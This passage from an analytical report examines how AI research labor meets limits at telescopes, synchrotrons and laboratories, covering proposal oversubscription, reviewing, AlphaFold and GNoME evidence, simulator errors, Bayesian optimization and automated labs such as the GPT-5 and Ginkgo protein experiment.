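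The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the science programs of Webb and Hubble, measures Hubble time in orbits of the Earth. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* offered up to 2,700 orbits, and in 2026 STScI counted requests for 20,487. ESO (2026) reported requests for about 1,970 hours in a new fast-track call for its own telescopes in Chile.

| Facility and round | Requested | Available | Ratio |
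|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, Cycle 5 | 99,782 hours | 8,009 hours | 12.5 |
| ALMA main array, Cycle 13 | over 37,000 hours | 4,300 hours | 8.6 |
| Hubble, Cycle 34 | 20,487 orbits | 2,700 orbits | 7.6 |
| ESO telescopes, first fast-track call | 1,970 hours | 460 hours | 4.3 |

Oversubscription varies widely between and within facilities. ALMA divides its time among regions, and ESO's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) gives an oversubscription ratio of 10.2 for European astronomers. In ESO's fast-track call, one of the four largest telescopes had a ratio of 7.1. Synchrotrons and neutron sources are usually less crowded, with roughly two or three requests for each available shift, though their most popular stations get more. X-ray lasers often have ratios of four or more because they can run few experiments at once.

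The ratio is only a rough guide to how much good science goes undone. A team that fails one year often submits much the same idea the next year, so that idea is counted twice. Other astronomers never apply because the odds are poor. Changes in total requests can also mislead. ESO (2025) reported that requests for its telescopes had roughly doubled, but that round covered a full year of observing, while earlier rounds had covered about half a year.

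### What more proposals would buy

When the hours are fixed, extra research labor can still improve the choice of what to observe. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and reviewers rank them perfectly. The average quality of the winners is then the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction that wins:

```
best 1 in 10:      0.1755   / 0.1   = 1.75
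best 1 in 100:     0.02665  / 0.01  = 2.67
best 1 in 1,000:   0.003367 / 0.001 = 3.37
```

The results are in standard deviations above the average proposal. Selecting 1 in 1,000 proposals instead of 1 in 10 takes a hundred times as many proposals and adds about 1.6 standard deviations. Each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

How much science this adds depends on how the value of a project rises with its quality. If value doubles with each standard deviation of quality, accepted proposals are worth 2.8 times the average proposal when 1 in 10 is accepted, 5.1 times at 1 in 100 and 8.3 times at 1 in 1,000. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, with a hundred times as many proposals, would therefore yield about three times as much science from the same hours. The gain would be larger if a few projects were worth vastly more than the rest, as may be true of major discoveries.

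The calculation assumes that the new proposals are as good on average as the old ones. Astronomers already submit their best ideas, so additional ones may be worse. Suppose the average AI proposal is one standard deviation below the average human one. Only one in 88 AI proposals would then reach the level that one in ten human proposals reaches, so about nine AI proposals would add as much competition at the top as one human proposal. If the AI is better than the astronomers, even a modest number of its proposals could take most of the observing time.

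The new proposals also have to differ from one another. A thousand agents built on the same model may keep proposing the same few observations, and choosing the best of a thousand near-copies is little better than choosing at random. Grant applications provide some evidence of this. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that a study of 5,700 confidential grant submissions and 131,000 published American awards found that language models made ideas more generic and more likely to repeat earlier projects.

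### Reviewers who disagree

Real reviewers rank proposals far from perfectly. ALMA assigns each proposal to ten reviewers, and each reviewer ranks ten proposals from best to worst. According to ALMA, about 26 percent of proposals receive both the best and the worst possible rank. If every reviewer ranked at random, the figure would be:

```
1 − 2 × 0.9^10 + 0.8^10 = 41 percent
```

So the reviewers do better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In a simple model where quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, a figure of 26 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' opinions of the same proposal. Averaging several opinions cancels much of the error. With n reviewers, the correlation between the average score and the underlying quality is:

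```
correlation = √[0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1))]
```

This gives 0.85 for ten reviewers and 0.45 for one. The gain from selection shrinks in proportion to the correlation.

| Proposals selected | Perfect ranking | Ten reviewers each | One reviewer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 1.51 |

If the number of proposals rises tenfold while the number of reviews stays the same, each proposal gets one review instead of ten. The winners' average quality then falls from 1.48 to 1.19, even though reviewers have ten times as many proposals to choose from. A facility can avoid some of this loss by rejecting weak proposals after a quick first reading and using the remaining reviews for the rest. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) describes how ESO's panels have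 done this. In the first round, three referees graded each proposal, and the lowest-graded proposals, which made up 30 percent of the time requested, were eliminated.

"Quality" in this model means whatever reviewers tend to agree on. If they share a prejudice against risky projects, more reviews will only make its effect more consistent. Discussion doesn't help much either. In ALMA's analysis, panelists who had met to discuss proposals disagreed only about 9 percent less than reviewers who never met.

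### The cost of competing

If teams spent an average of 40 hours on each Webb proposal, the 2,930 proposals in the latest round would have taken about 117,000 hours, or some 15 hours of astronomers' time for every hour of telescope time granted. Those 15 hours might cost about $1,000. Webb cost about $10 billion, so if it observes for 8,000 hours a year for twenty years, construction alone comes to more than $60,000 per observing hour. The competition is therefore worth its cost if it improves the choice of observations by even a few percent.

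AI could take over almost all the work of writing proposals, which would leave reviewing as the main work. ALMA had trouble with reviewing before AI agents could write proposals. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) report in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* that by 2019 its panels needed 158 reviewers, three times as many as in 2011, and that each of them read about 100 proposals. In 2021 ALMA began moving to a system in which every proposing team must supply someone to review ten other proposals. ALMA automatically rejects the proposal of any team that doesn't finish its reviews. About 1,100 people now write some 16,000 reviews a year, and in a survey, reviewers rated 10 percent of them as low quality.

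Reviewing capacity under this system grows with demand, since applicants write ten reviews for each proposal they submit. This also discourages mass submission, because an astronomer who sent in 100 AI-written proposals would have to write 1,000 reviews. The deterrent disappears if AI writes the reviews too, so it depends on whether facilities allow that.

### AI-written proposals and the facilities' response

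Astronomers have taken up AI writing tools quickly. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that models helped write 54 percent of astronomy papers in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Most authors who disclose using them say it was for grammar or clarity, so the figures don't measure how often AI supplied the ideas. Astronomers seem to have been slower to use AI for proposals. When ESO surveyed its telescope users, 20 to 30 percent of the 827 who answered said they used language models to prepare proposals, and about 3 percent used them for reviewing.

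AI's effect on the number of proposals is harder to see. Webb received 1,173 proposals in its first round and 2,377 in its fourth, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. The fifth round brought 23 percent more than the fourth. The number of lead investigators rose almost 17 percent, according to STScI's *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals for Webb's Fifth Year*, so proposals per lead investigator rose only about 5 percent. AI may have helped some newcomers write their first proposal, but astronomers were not yet using it to submit dozens each.

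ALMA's record is similar. It received about 1,800 proposals in 2018 and about 1,600 in 2025, so the first years of capable language models brought no increase. In 2026 the number rose by about an eighth, excluding the largest programs, though a single year's rise could have many causes.

Astronomers have a strong incentive to submit more proposals. At Webb's acceptance rate of about 9 percent, ten equally good and unrelated proposals would give an astronomer a 60 percent chance of winning at least once. The hours are fixed, so any time she wins is unavailable to other applicants. Whole fields have a similar incentive, because STScI first gives each panel hours in proportion to the time its applicants request. If one of ten equal panels doubled its requests, its share of the telescope would rise from 10 to 18 percent. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn proposers that the process is not a lottery,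 and mention that the people who submitted the most proposals in the fifth round won nothing. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns only a few people.

Facilities have so far mostly regulated how people use AI rather than how many proposals they send:

- STScI's *JWST Key Policies* allows AI-generated material if the team describes it, and disqualifies teams that don't. Invented references also lead to disqualification. STScI can reject sets of nearly identical proposals from the same team, but it states no limit on how many different ones a person may submit.
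- STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* moved many requests of 20 to 50 hours to panels that never meet, to cope with the expected load in the round that closed in September 2026. Lead investigators in that round may have to review proposals in the next one.
- ESO's *Call for Proposals for Period 118* (2026) forbids any use of AI to evaluate proposals, as a breach of confidentiality. Webb's reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools either.

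The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has gone further. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each investigator and refused those that AI substantially wrote (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025). Only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, so the cap affects few applicants. An observatory could easily adopt the same rule, but a cap per person loses its effect if agents help many more people apply.

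AI may already be making reviewers' work harder. Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, studied European postdoctoral fellowships and found that only about 5 percent of proposals now score below the 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in earlier years. They attribute the drop to AI-assisted writing, which they say makes weak ideas read as well as strong ones. Their evidence is the timing, and better applicants would have produced the same pattern. But if polished prose did reduce the correlation between scores and quality from 0.85 to 0.5, the gain from choosing the best 1 in 10 would drop from 1.48 to 0.88.

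AI reviewers could restore some of the lost accuracy. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) presents language models as a cheaper and more consistent way to rank proposals. *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on reviewing and grading at ESO. A system in *AstroReview* (2025) was 87 percent accurate at identifying proposals that had won telescope time.

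An accuracy of 87 percent is less impressive when few proposals win time. Suppose 80 of 1,000 proposals deserve time, and the system is right 87 percent of the time about both good and bad ones. It will choose 70 of the 80 and 120 of the others, so only 37 percent of its choices will be correct. It could still save reviewers from reading the remaining 810. Better systems are difficult to train because observatories keep rejected proposals confidential. A system trained on past decisions will also learn past committees' mistakes.

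### Observations that many people can use

Any number of people can analyze the same observation, so AI agents can still have work when telescope time is short. Most Webb data become public after the observing team has had exclusive access for 12 months. In the latest round, 28 percent of the hours will produce data that anyone can use immediately.

Data reuse is already a large part of astronomy. For more than a decade, more papers each year have come from Hubble's archive than from the teams that requested the observations. By the end of 2024, 2,670 ALMA observing projects had led to 4,190 papers, or about 1.6 per project. That ratio doesn't show how much outsiders contributed, because the original teams can publish several papers from one project. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile relies on reuse almost completely. It will photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years,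 and most of its users will never request a target.

Cheap AI labor could also let more archival research go ahead without a grant. Webb's latest round included 231 proposals for archival research, and 24 succeeded. These proposals don't compete for telescope hours. The applicants mostly need money to pay people to analyze the data, and AI could do much of that analysis.

The archive cannot fully replace new observations. It contains what earlier astronomers chose to observe, and a faint galaxy that Webb observed for one hour may need twenty hours to show its chemical composition. Supernovae and other brief events cannot be observed later if no telescope recorded them. Having many analysts also produces false discoveries. If 1,000 agents each test a wrong idea on old data, with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 50 will report a discovery. Astronomers would have to check many of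 these with new observations, which would lengthen the queue for the telescope.

### More from the same machine

Software can also run a telescope. Sandle (2026), in *AI Takes the controls*, reports that an AI system observed the night sky in what the article calls the first use of a "self-driving" telescope. The possible gain is smaller where people already run the instrument well. On Webb, 8,009 hours were granted for a year of 8,760, so there are few idle hours to fill.

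Some of those hours go to turning the telescope and setting up instruments. If this took 30 percent of the time and better scheduling halved it, the telescope would collect light for 85 percent of its hours instead of 70, a gain of about a fifth. A large pool of approved projects makes it easier to keep Webb busy, but more of them then run late, so STScI cut the offer for the next round to 7,700 hours.

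Webb can also use two instruments at once. The latest program includes 1,000 hours in which a second camera photographs a nearby patch of sky while another team makes its own observation. These hours take almost no extra telescope time, but the team using the second camera cannot choose where the telescope points.

Upgrading an X-ray source can increase its capacity far more than better scheduling can. The European Synchrotron in Grenoble replaced its accelerator ring for about €150 million and made its X-rays about 100 times brighter. For the experiments that benefit most, collecting data can take minutes instead of hours. People then have to change samples faster and process much more data, and AI is better suited to processing data than to changing samples. The upgrade left all users without X-rays for about 20 months.

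### Building another one

A new facility takes much longer. Construction of ALMA began in 2003 and cost about $1.4 billion, and outside astronomers first used it in 2011, when only part of the array was finished. In 2002 NASA chose the company that would build Webb, and it launched the telescope at the end of 2021. Work on the European Spallation Source, a neutron source in Sweden, began in 2014 and was still unfinished in 2025. If AI labor kept growing tenfold a year, it would grow a millionfold in six years, which is less time than any of these projects has taken. Planners would therefore have to order machines long before they knew how much demand AI would create.

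AI could shorten the design work and some of the testing, but giant mirrors, magnets and tunnels still need specialized manufacturers. Smaller instruments can also add capacity. Many projects that apply to a crowded facility could use a smaller telescope or a laboratory X-ray source, which takes a few years or less to build, leaving the largest machines for work that nothing else can do.

Where a facility goes also affects who does research with it. In *My Precious!* (2017), Christian Helmers and Henry Overman studied Diamond Light Source, a £380 million British synchrotron. The government chose a site in Oxfordshire over one near Manchester, which Helmers and Overman used for comparison because a region that almost won should resemble the winner in most ways that matter for research. Related research grew in a tight cluster around the new synchrotron. This is good evidence that scientists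 and a large machine are more productive close together, but weaker evidence that the machine raised the country's total output, because some of the research near Oxford might otherwise have taken place elsewhere.

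## How far simulation and better-chosen experiments reduce laboratory work

Structural biologists are among the main users of synchrotrons such as Diamond. Since July 2021 they have also been able to download predicted shapes for proteins that nobody has put in an X-ray beam. Such computation can replace an experiment, filter candidates before a laboratory tests them, or use the results so far to choose the next experiment. A replaced experiment needs no instrument time. Filtering and choosing produce more useful results per experiment, and laboratories may respond by running more experiments.

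### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, uses the order of the amino acids to predict where each one sits in the folded chain, and gives a confidence score for each prediction. It relies mainly on evolutionary evidence. If the amino acids at two positions in the chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein.

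Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and released by April 2018, and on some of the program's own confident predictions. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that measuring one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and that scientists have worked out about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s. At $100,000 each, those structures would have cost about $13 billion.

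### Structural biologists' experiments since 2021

AlphaFold's predictions have not simply replaced experiments in structural biology. Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the field's public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and found no decline after AlphaFold's release in 2021. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60 percent of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release.

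One reason is that AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer wants to see the shape it takes with a drug attached. The predictions also contain errors. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 of them with experimental data in 2024 and found that roughly 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were clearly in the wrong position, though they still called the predictions "often astonishingly accurate". Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that experts keep doing the work they trained for even when it has become less useful.

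AlphaFold did change how crystallographers determine protein structures. An X-ray measurement doesn't give the structure directly, and the easiest way to work it out is to start from the known shape of a similar protein. For an unusual protein, there was often no similar protein with a known shape. By early 2024, more than half of the crystallographers who used this method on an unusual protein were starting from an AlphaFold prediction.

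This reduces the work of analysis, but somebody still has to make the protein, grow a crystal and take it to the synchrotron. Most projects fail during that physical work. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that fewer than 3 percent of the proteins chosen for the Protein Structure Initiative, a large American program that ran from 2000 to 2017, led to a finished structure.

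Other studies find that experiments increased. Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins and found that the number of new structures rose by 41 percent for those that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence throughout, relative to the others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than other structural biologists, though these researchers may already have been more productive.

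These increases can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total, because both studies compare one group with another. Suppose laboratories solve 100 well-predicted and 100 poorly predicted proteins a year. If 17 projects move from the second group to the first, the first becomes 41 percent larger than the second (117 against 83), but the total is still 200. So the evidence suggests that the amount of laboratory work stayed about the same and some of it moved from one group to another.

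Researchers disagree about where laboratory work moved. Mohnen and Gans find that follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent, while the number of first structures of new proteins did not rise, and those proteins were more often close relatives of solved ones. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that the share of work going to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. Part of the conflict comes from what each team measures, since a share can stop falling without anyone studying more new proteins. The question matters because later AI systems will learn from the proteins that laboratories choose to measure now.

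All of these findings concern AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins attach to drugs, DNA and one another, so it could replace experiments that AlphaFold 2 couldn't.

### Wings and wind tunnels

Aircraft design has a longer record of replacing physical tests with computation. Boeing says its engineers tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Achieving this 86 percent cut took about 800,000 processor-hours on supercomputers. Some of the reduction must reflect three decades of experience with jet wings, but much of it came from simulation.

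Boeing flew six 787 test aircraft for about 20 months before regulators approved the design, even though engineers know the equations of airflow and had decades of wind-tunnel measurements to check their simulations against.

Boeing also designs a new airliner only about once a decade, so cheaper answers did not bring a flood of new wings to test. Biologists have hundreds of millions of known proteins, and nearly all of them have never had a measured structure. The total amount of laboratory work is a product of two things:

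```
laboratory work = questions asked × experiments per question
```

Simulation and better planning reduce the number of experiments needed to answer each question. But if a method cuts that number to a sixth and AI agents investigate ten times as many questions, total laboratory work still rises by two-thirds.

### Hundreds of thousands of untested crystals

Filtering matters most where computers produce candidates by the million. Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 looked stable, meaning the calculations found no mixture of other compounds with lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods had found 48,000 stable materials. By the time of publication, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000, about 0.2 percent. Few laboratories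 had tried to make the rest, so they can't be counted as failures.

Synthesis is the slow step. A standard calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a compound's stability, while trying to make the compound can take months, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

Researchers at Berkeley built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, partly to close this gap. In November 2023, they reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 crystals.

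Four months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that none of the materials was new. Their main objection concerned disorder. A prediction might put iron atoms in one set of positions in a crystal and cobalt atoms in another. In a furnace, elements this similar often scatter at random over both sets, and the result may be a known compound. Leeman and colleagues concluded that this had probably happened in two-thirds of the claimed successes.

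Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had already replied to early criticism in a post that Chemistry World reported. He accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one material because it had been in the training data, and rechecked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive, leaving 36 successes out of 57.

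The A-Lab therefore showed that robots can make most of the compounds on a list of predictions, but not that the list contained new materials. A quick computer check might have caught the problem beforehand. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took a few seconds to find close matches among known crystals for all 43 of the A-Lab's products, including two made with human help.

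### A better filter

A more careful test came from the University of Florida in November 2026. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues chose 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so, and melted together the ingredients for each. Eight formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal of the same composition. Other laboratories had already reported three of the eight.

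Afterward, Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for properties that would have distinguished the successes from the failures. All eight successes were among the 11 compounds that passed three checks: a low risk of disorder, a calculated energy that indicated stability, and no vibrations that would make the crystal structure unstable. The first check used a model from *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025).

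| Compounds attempted | Number | Formed | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 8 | 4.3 |
| Passed the three checks | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Failed at least one check | 23 | 0 | – |

If the laboratory had used these criteria from the start, it could have skipped two-thirds of its attempts without missing any of its successes. But Di Gianluca and colleagues chose the criteria after seeing the results, and criteria chosen this way nearly always do worse on new compounds.

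Choosing the right family of compounds also helps. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within a family that chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) filtered for compounds that seemed possible to make in a laboratory, then made 7 of 16 in three days. Other scientists had already reported six of those seven.

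Filters also reject good candidates. According to *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a common cut-off for calculated stability would reject 7,132 (16 percent) of 44,541 materials that laboratories have made. These losses matter little when hundreds of thousands of candidates remain. The larger problem is that too many remain to test. Even if a filter rejected 99 percent of the 380,000 crystals, a laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace would need three years to test the other 3,800.

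### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator that is accurate in one setting can mislead in another. The calculations in the crystal databases assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but a furnace runs at a thousand degrees or more, and heat favors disorder. In the Florida test, the disorder model gave 14 of the 34 compounds a more than 50% chance of being disordered, and none of the 14 formed as predicted.

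Aerodynamic simulators have a similar weakness. They approximate the small swirls in turbulent air with formulas that engineers have adjusted to match measurements, mostly of air that follows the surface of a wing. Near a stall, the air breaks away from the surface and the formulas become much less reliable. Adjusting a simulator to match measurements makes its errors cancel under the measured conditions, but they may not cancel under others.

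A simulator's errors matter more in a large search than a few spot checks would suggest. Suppose a simulator is right about nearly every design but badly overrates one in 10,000, scoring it higher than any design that really works. An engineer who tries 100 designs has about a 1 percent chance of hitting one of these errors. An AI agent that tries a million will find about 100 of them, all at the top of its list. If the laboratory then tests the 50 highest-scoring designs, all 50 will fail. This happens even if the agent has no intention to cheat, because it picks the designs with the highest scores.

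Smaller errors in the scores also mislead. If they vary as much as the designs' real quality does, then on average half of the top-scoring design's apparent advantage is error. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, reports that top-scoring molecules designed by AI often underperform once chemists make them, as one would expect from such errors.

Comparing simulators is an easy way to catch some of their errors. Of the 31 Florida compounds that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another. An agent could reject such compounds or send them for a more careful calculation. But simulators that share an assumption will also share its errors, so a laboratory still has to test a few candidates early and correct the simulator before the search continues.

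### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimization is a method for choosing experiments one at a time, using both a model's predictions and how uncertain those predictions are. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. A test at 60 degrees gave a yield of 40 percent, and one at 100 degrees gave 60 percent.

The method starts from rough assumptions, which here are that yields average 50 percent, typically vary by 20 points, and are similar at nearby temperatures (yields 20 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.61). It combines these assumptions with the two results to predict the yield at every other temperature. The *expected gain* is the average improvement on the best result so far, counting any result below 60 percent as no gain.

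| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 50% | 12 points | 1.3 points |
| 110° | 60% | 9 points | 3.6 points |
| 120° | 57% | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| 140° | 52% | 20 points | 4.4 points |

The highest predicted yield is at 110 degrees, but that is so close to an earlier test that the result is unlikely to be much better. The method chooses 120 degrees, where the predicted yield is slightly lower but a large improvement is more likely. If that test gives a 70 percent yield, the chemist adds the result to the data and the method recommends 140 degrees next.

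Researchers measure the benefit with an *acceleration factor*, the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a target divided by the number the new method needs. A search that takes 5 experiments instead of 30 has an acceleration factor of 6.

In *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (2020), Brian Rohr, Helge Stein and colleagues tested several methods that use earlier results to choose the next experiment. They simulated searches through four collections of 2,121 catalysts whose performance had already been measured. The best methods were up to 20 times faster than testing catalysts at random, but some that were poorly suited to the goal were much slower. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), a survey of published comparisons, Adedire Adesiji and colleagues found a median acceleration factor of 6, with larger gains when experimenters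 had more variables to adjust.

If a laboratory could save sixfold on all its work, the effect in the growth formula would be the same as multiplying its physical inputs by six. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a physical share of 30 percent, a thousandfold increase in research labor would then raise output about 20 times instead of 3.3 times.

Real savings are probably smaller, because the usual baseline is random testing and an experienced chemist does better than that. The method also needs a goal that the laboratory can measure and score, such as yield, and much exploratory research has no such goal.

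Choosing one experiment at a time can also be slower. If each test takes a week and the laboratory has room for 30 at once, it can finish all 30 in one week, while a more efficient search that runs five tests in sequence takes five weeks. Methods that choose several experiments per round save fewer tests but finish sooner. A laboratory short of materials would prefer to run one test at a time, while one racing a competitor might prefer to run all 30 at once.

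### Fewer experiments in some fields, more in others

Computation reduces laboratory work most clearly where engineers have checked their simulators against many measurements and have a limited number of designs to settle. Aircraft wings and many electronic circuits meet both conditions. A chemical company with a fixed range of products may also need fewer tests overall if it chooses its tests well, because it will run out of processes to improve.

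A scientist who needs only a protein's rough shape can use a prediction instead of measuring the structure. But laboratories have kept measuring structures at the same rate as before, and predictions have led to new work elsewhere. Hill and Stein estimate that the number of research papers on proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on other proteins. In one case they describe, the biochemist Andrea Pauli was studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein led her team to suspect that it was involved in fusion, and they ran further experiments to confirm it.

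In materials science, prediction has increased the demand for laboratory work far more than filtering out poor candidates has reduced it. Before GNoME, chemists looking for a new stable crystal had to come up with candidates themselves. Now they can choose from hundreds of thousands of predicted ones, and furnace time limits how many they can make.

Drug research has the least to gain from a predicted structure alone. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug testing on the proteins that AlphaFold had newly described, although their estimate is imprecise. They suggest that drug developers first need to know what a protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease, which takes long experiments on cells and animals.

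## Automated laboratories and how fast they can add capacity

Even with filters and better-chosen experiments, many laboratories have more tests than their staff can run by hand. In an *automated laboratory*, robots do the manual work, and in the newest ones an AI model also chooses what they do next. Robots can work through nights and weekends, so a laboratory can use its existing instruments more. That raises capacity quickly, but the gain soon reaches its limit because each instrument can run at most 168 hours a week.

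### One cycle from plan to result

The best-documented example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds and runs laboratory robots. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a search for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, which includes the machinery that builds the protein encoded in the DNA. Salts, sugars and other ingredients keep the reaction going. One cycle of the search went like this:

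1. GPT-5 designed a plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus samples whose results were already known.
2. A program checked the design and rejected any plate that called for a missing reagent or for a volume the machines couldn't dispense.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the design into instructions for each instrument.
4. Robots filled the wells. One machine moved droplets with sound waves, others added the DNA and lysate, and robotic arms and a track carried the plate between them.
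5. The plate sat in an incubator at 30 degrees, usually for 20 hours.
6. A reader measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so the brightness showed how much of it the mixture had made.
7. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed more plates.

Ginkgo's robotic laboratory kept many plates in progress at once and finished about 580 in six months, or a little over three a day. Plates still had to queue, and some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when other work kept the machines busy.

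### Fixed lines, carts and mobile robots

The oldest kind of automated laboratory is a fixed line that repeats one procedure. One such line, at the drug company Recursion in Salt Lake City, can photograph up to 2.2 million cell samples a week, according to Scientific American. A fixed line is hard to adapt. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) notes that basic research changes its procedures often, so many laboratories can't justify the very high cost of one.

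Ginkgo puts each instrument on a wheeled cart with its own robotic arm, and its staff can rearrange the carts for a new procedure. A mobile robot needs less new equipment, because it drives between instruments in an ordinary laboratory. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites one that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. Most such robots still follow fixed rules, and a robot that could operate any instrument, as a person does, remains a goal.

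A *cloud laboratory* is one that scientists use remotely, whatever kind of robots it has. Ginkgo's customers type a procedure in plain language and get a price for it.

The number of experiments a day varies enormously among these systems.

| Laboratory | Experiments | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, new materials from powders | 353 in 17 days | 21 |
| Robot arm testing water samples, China | 40 to 45 a day | 43 |
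| Mobile robot, chemistry | 688 in 8 days | 86 |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, protein mixtures | almost 150,000 measurements in 6 months | 820 |
| Recursion, images of cells | up to 2.2 million a week | 314,000 |

An "experiment" in the table can be a crucible of powder in a furnace or a tiny drop of liquid in a well, so the comparison mostly shows how much easier it is to automate small liquid samples.

### What GPT-5 and the robots achieved

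GPT-5's best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and made 27 percent more of it per liter. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures to find this one.

By Smith and colleagues' cost figures, about half of the savings came from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. Another two-fifths came from the higher yield, and the last tenth from cheaper salts, sugars and other reagents. The researchers had already set the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA in their standard recipe, so GPT-5's part was to find mixtures that worked well at those amounts.

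After three of the six rounds, Ginkgo's staff also changed the DNA and improved the lysate preparation. In the next round, GPT-5 got internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but because these changes came together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

The paper credits eight people with loading reagents and doing the manual experiments, eight with making lysate and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instrument instructions that the software used. When GPT-5 noted in its notebook that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, staff reformulated several reagents by trial and error. The typical variation between copies then fell from over 40 percent to 17 percent.

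GPT-5 made serious mistakes in only two of the 480 plates it designed. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and none made any protein.

The result may not carry over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, and it produced six of them in amounts large enough for a standard test to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists this among the limits of the work, along with the need for experienced people to handle reagents and improve procedures.

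### What still goes wrong

Many failures are obvious, such as a jammed rack or a spilled sample. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, an alert goes to a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a person control a laboratory's robot remotely (*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*). If this works reliably, one technician could look after several laboratories overnight.

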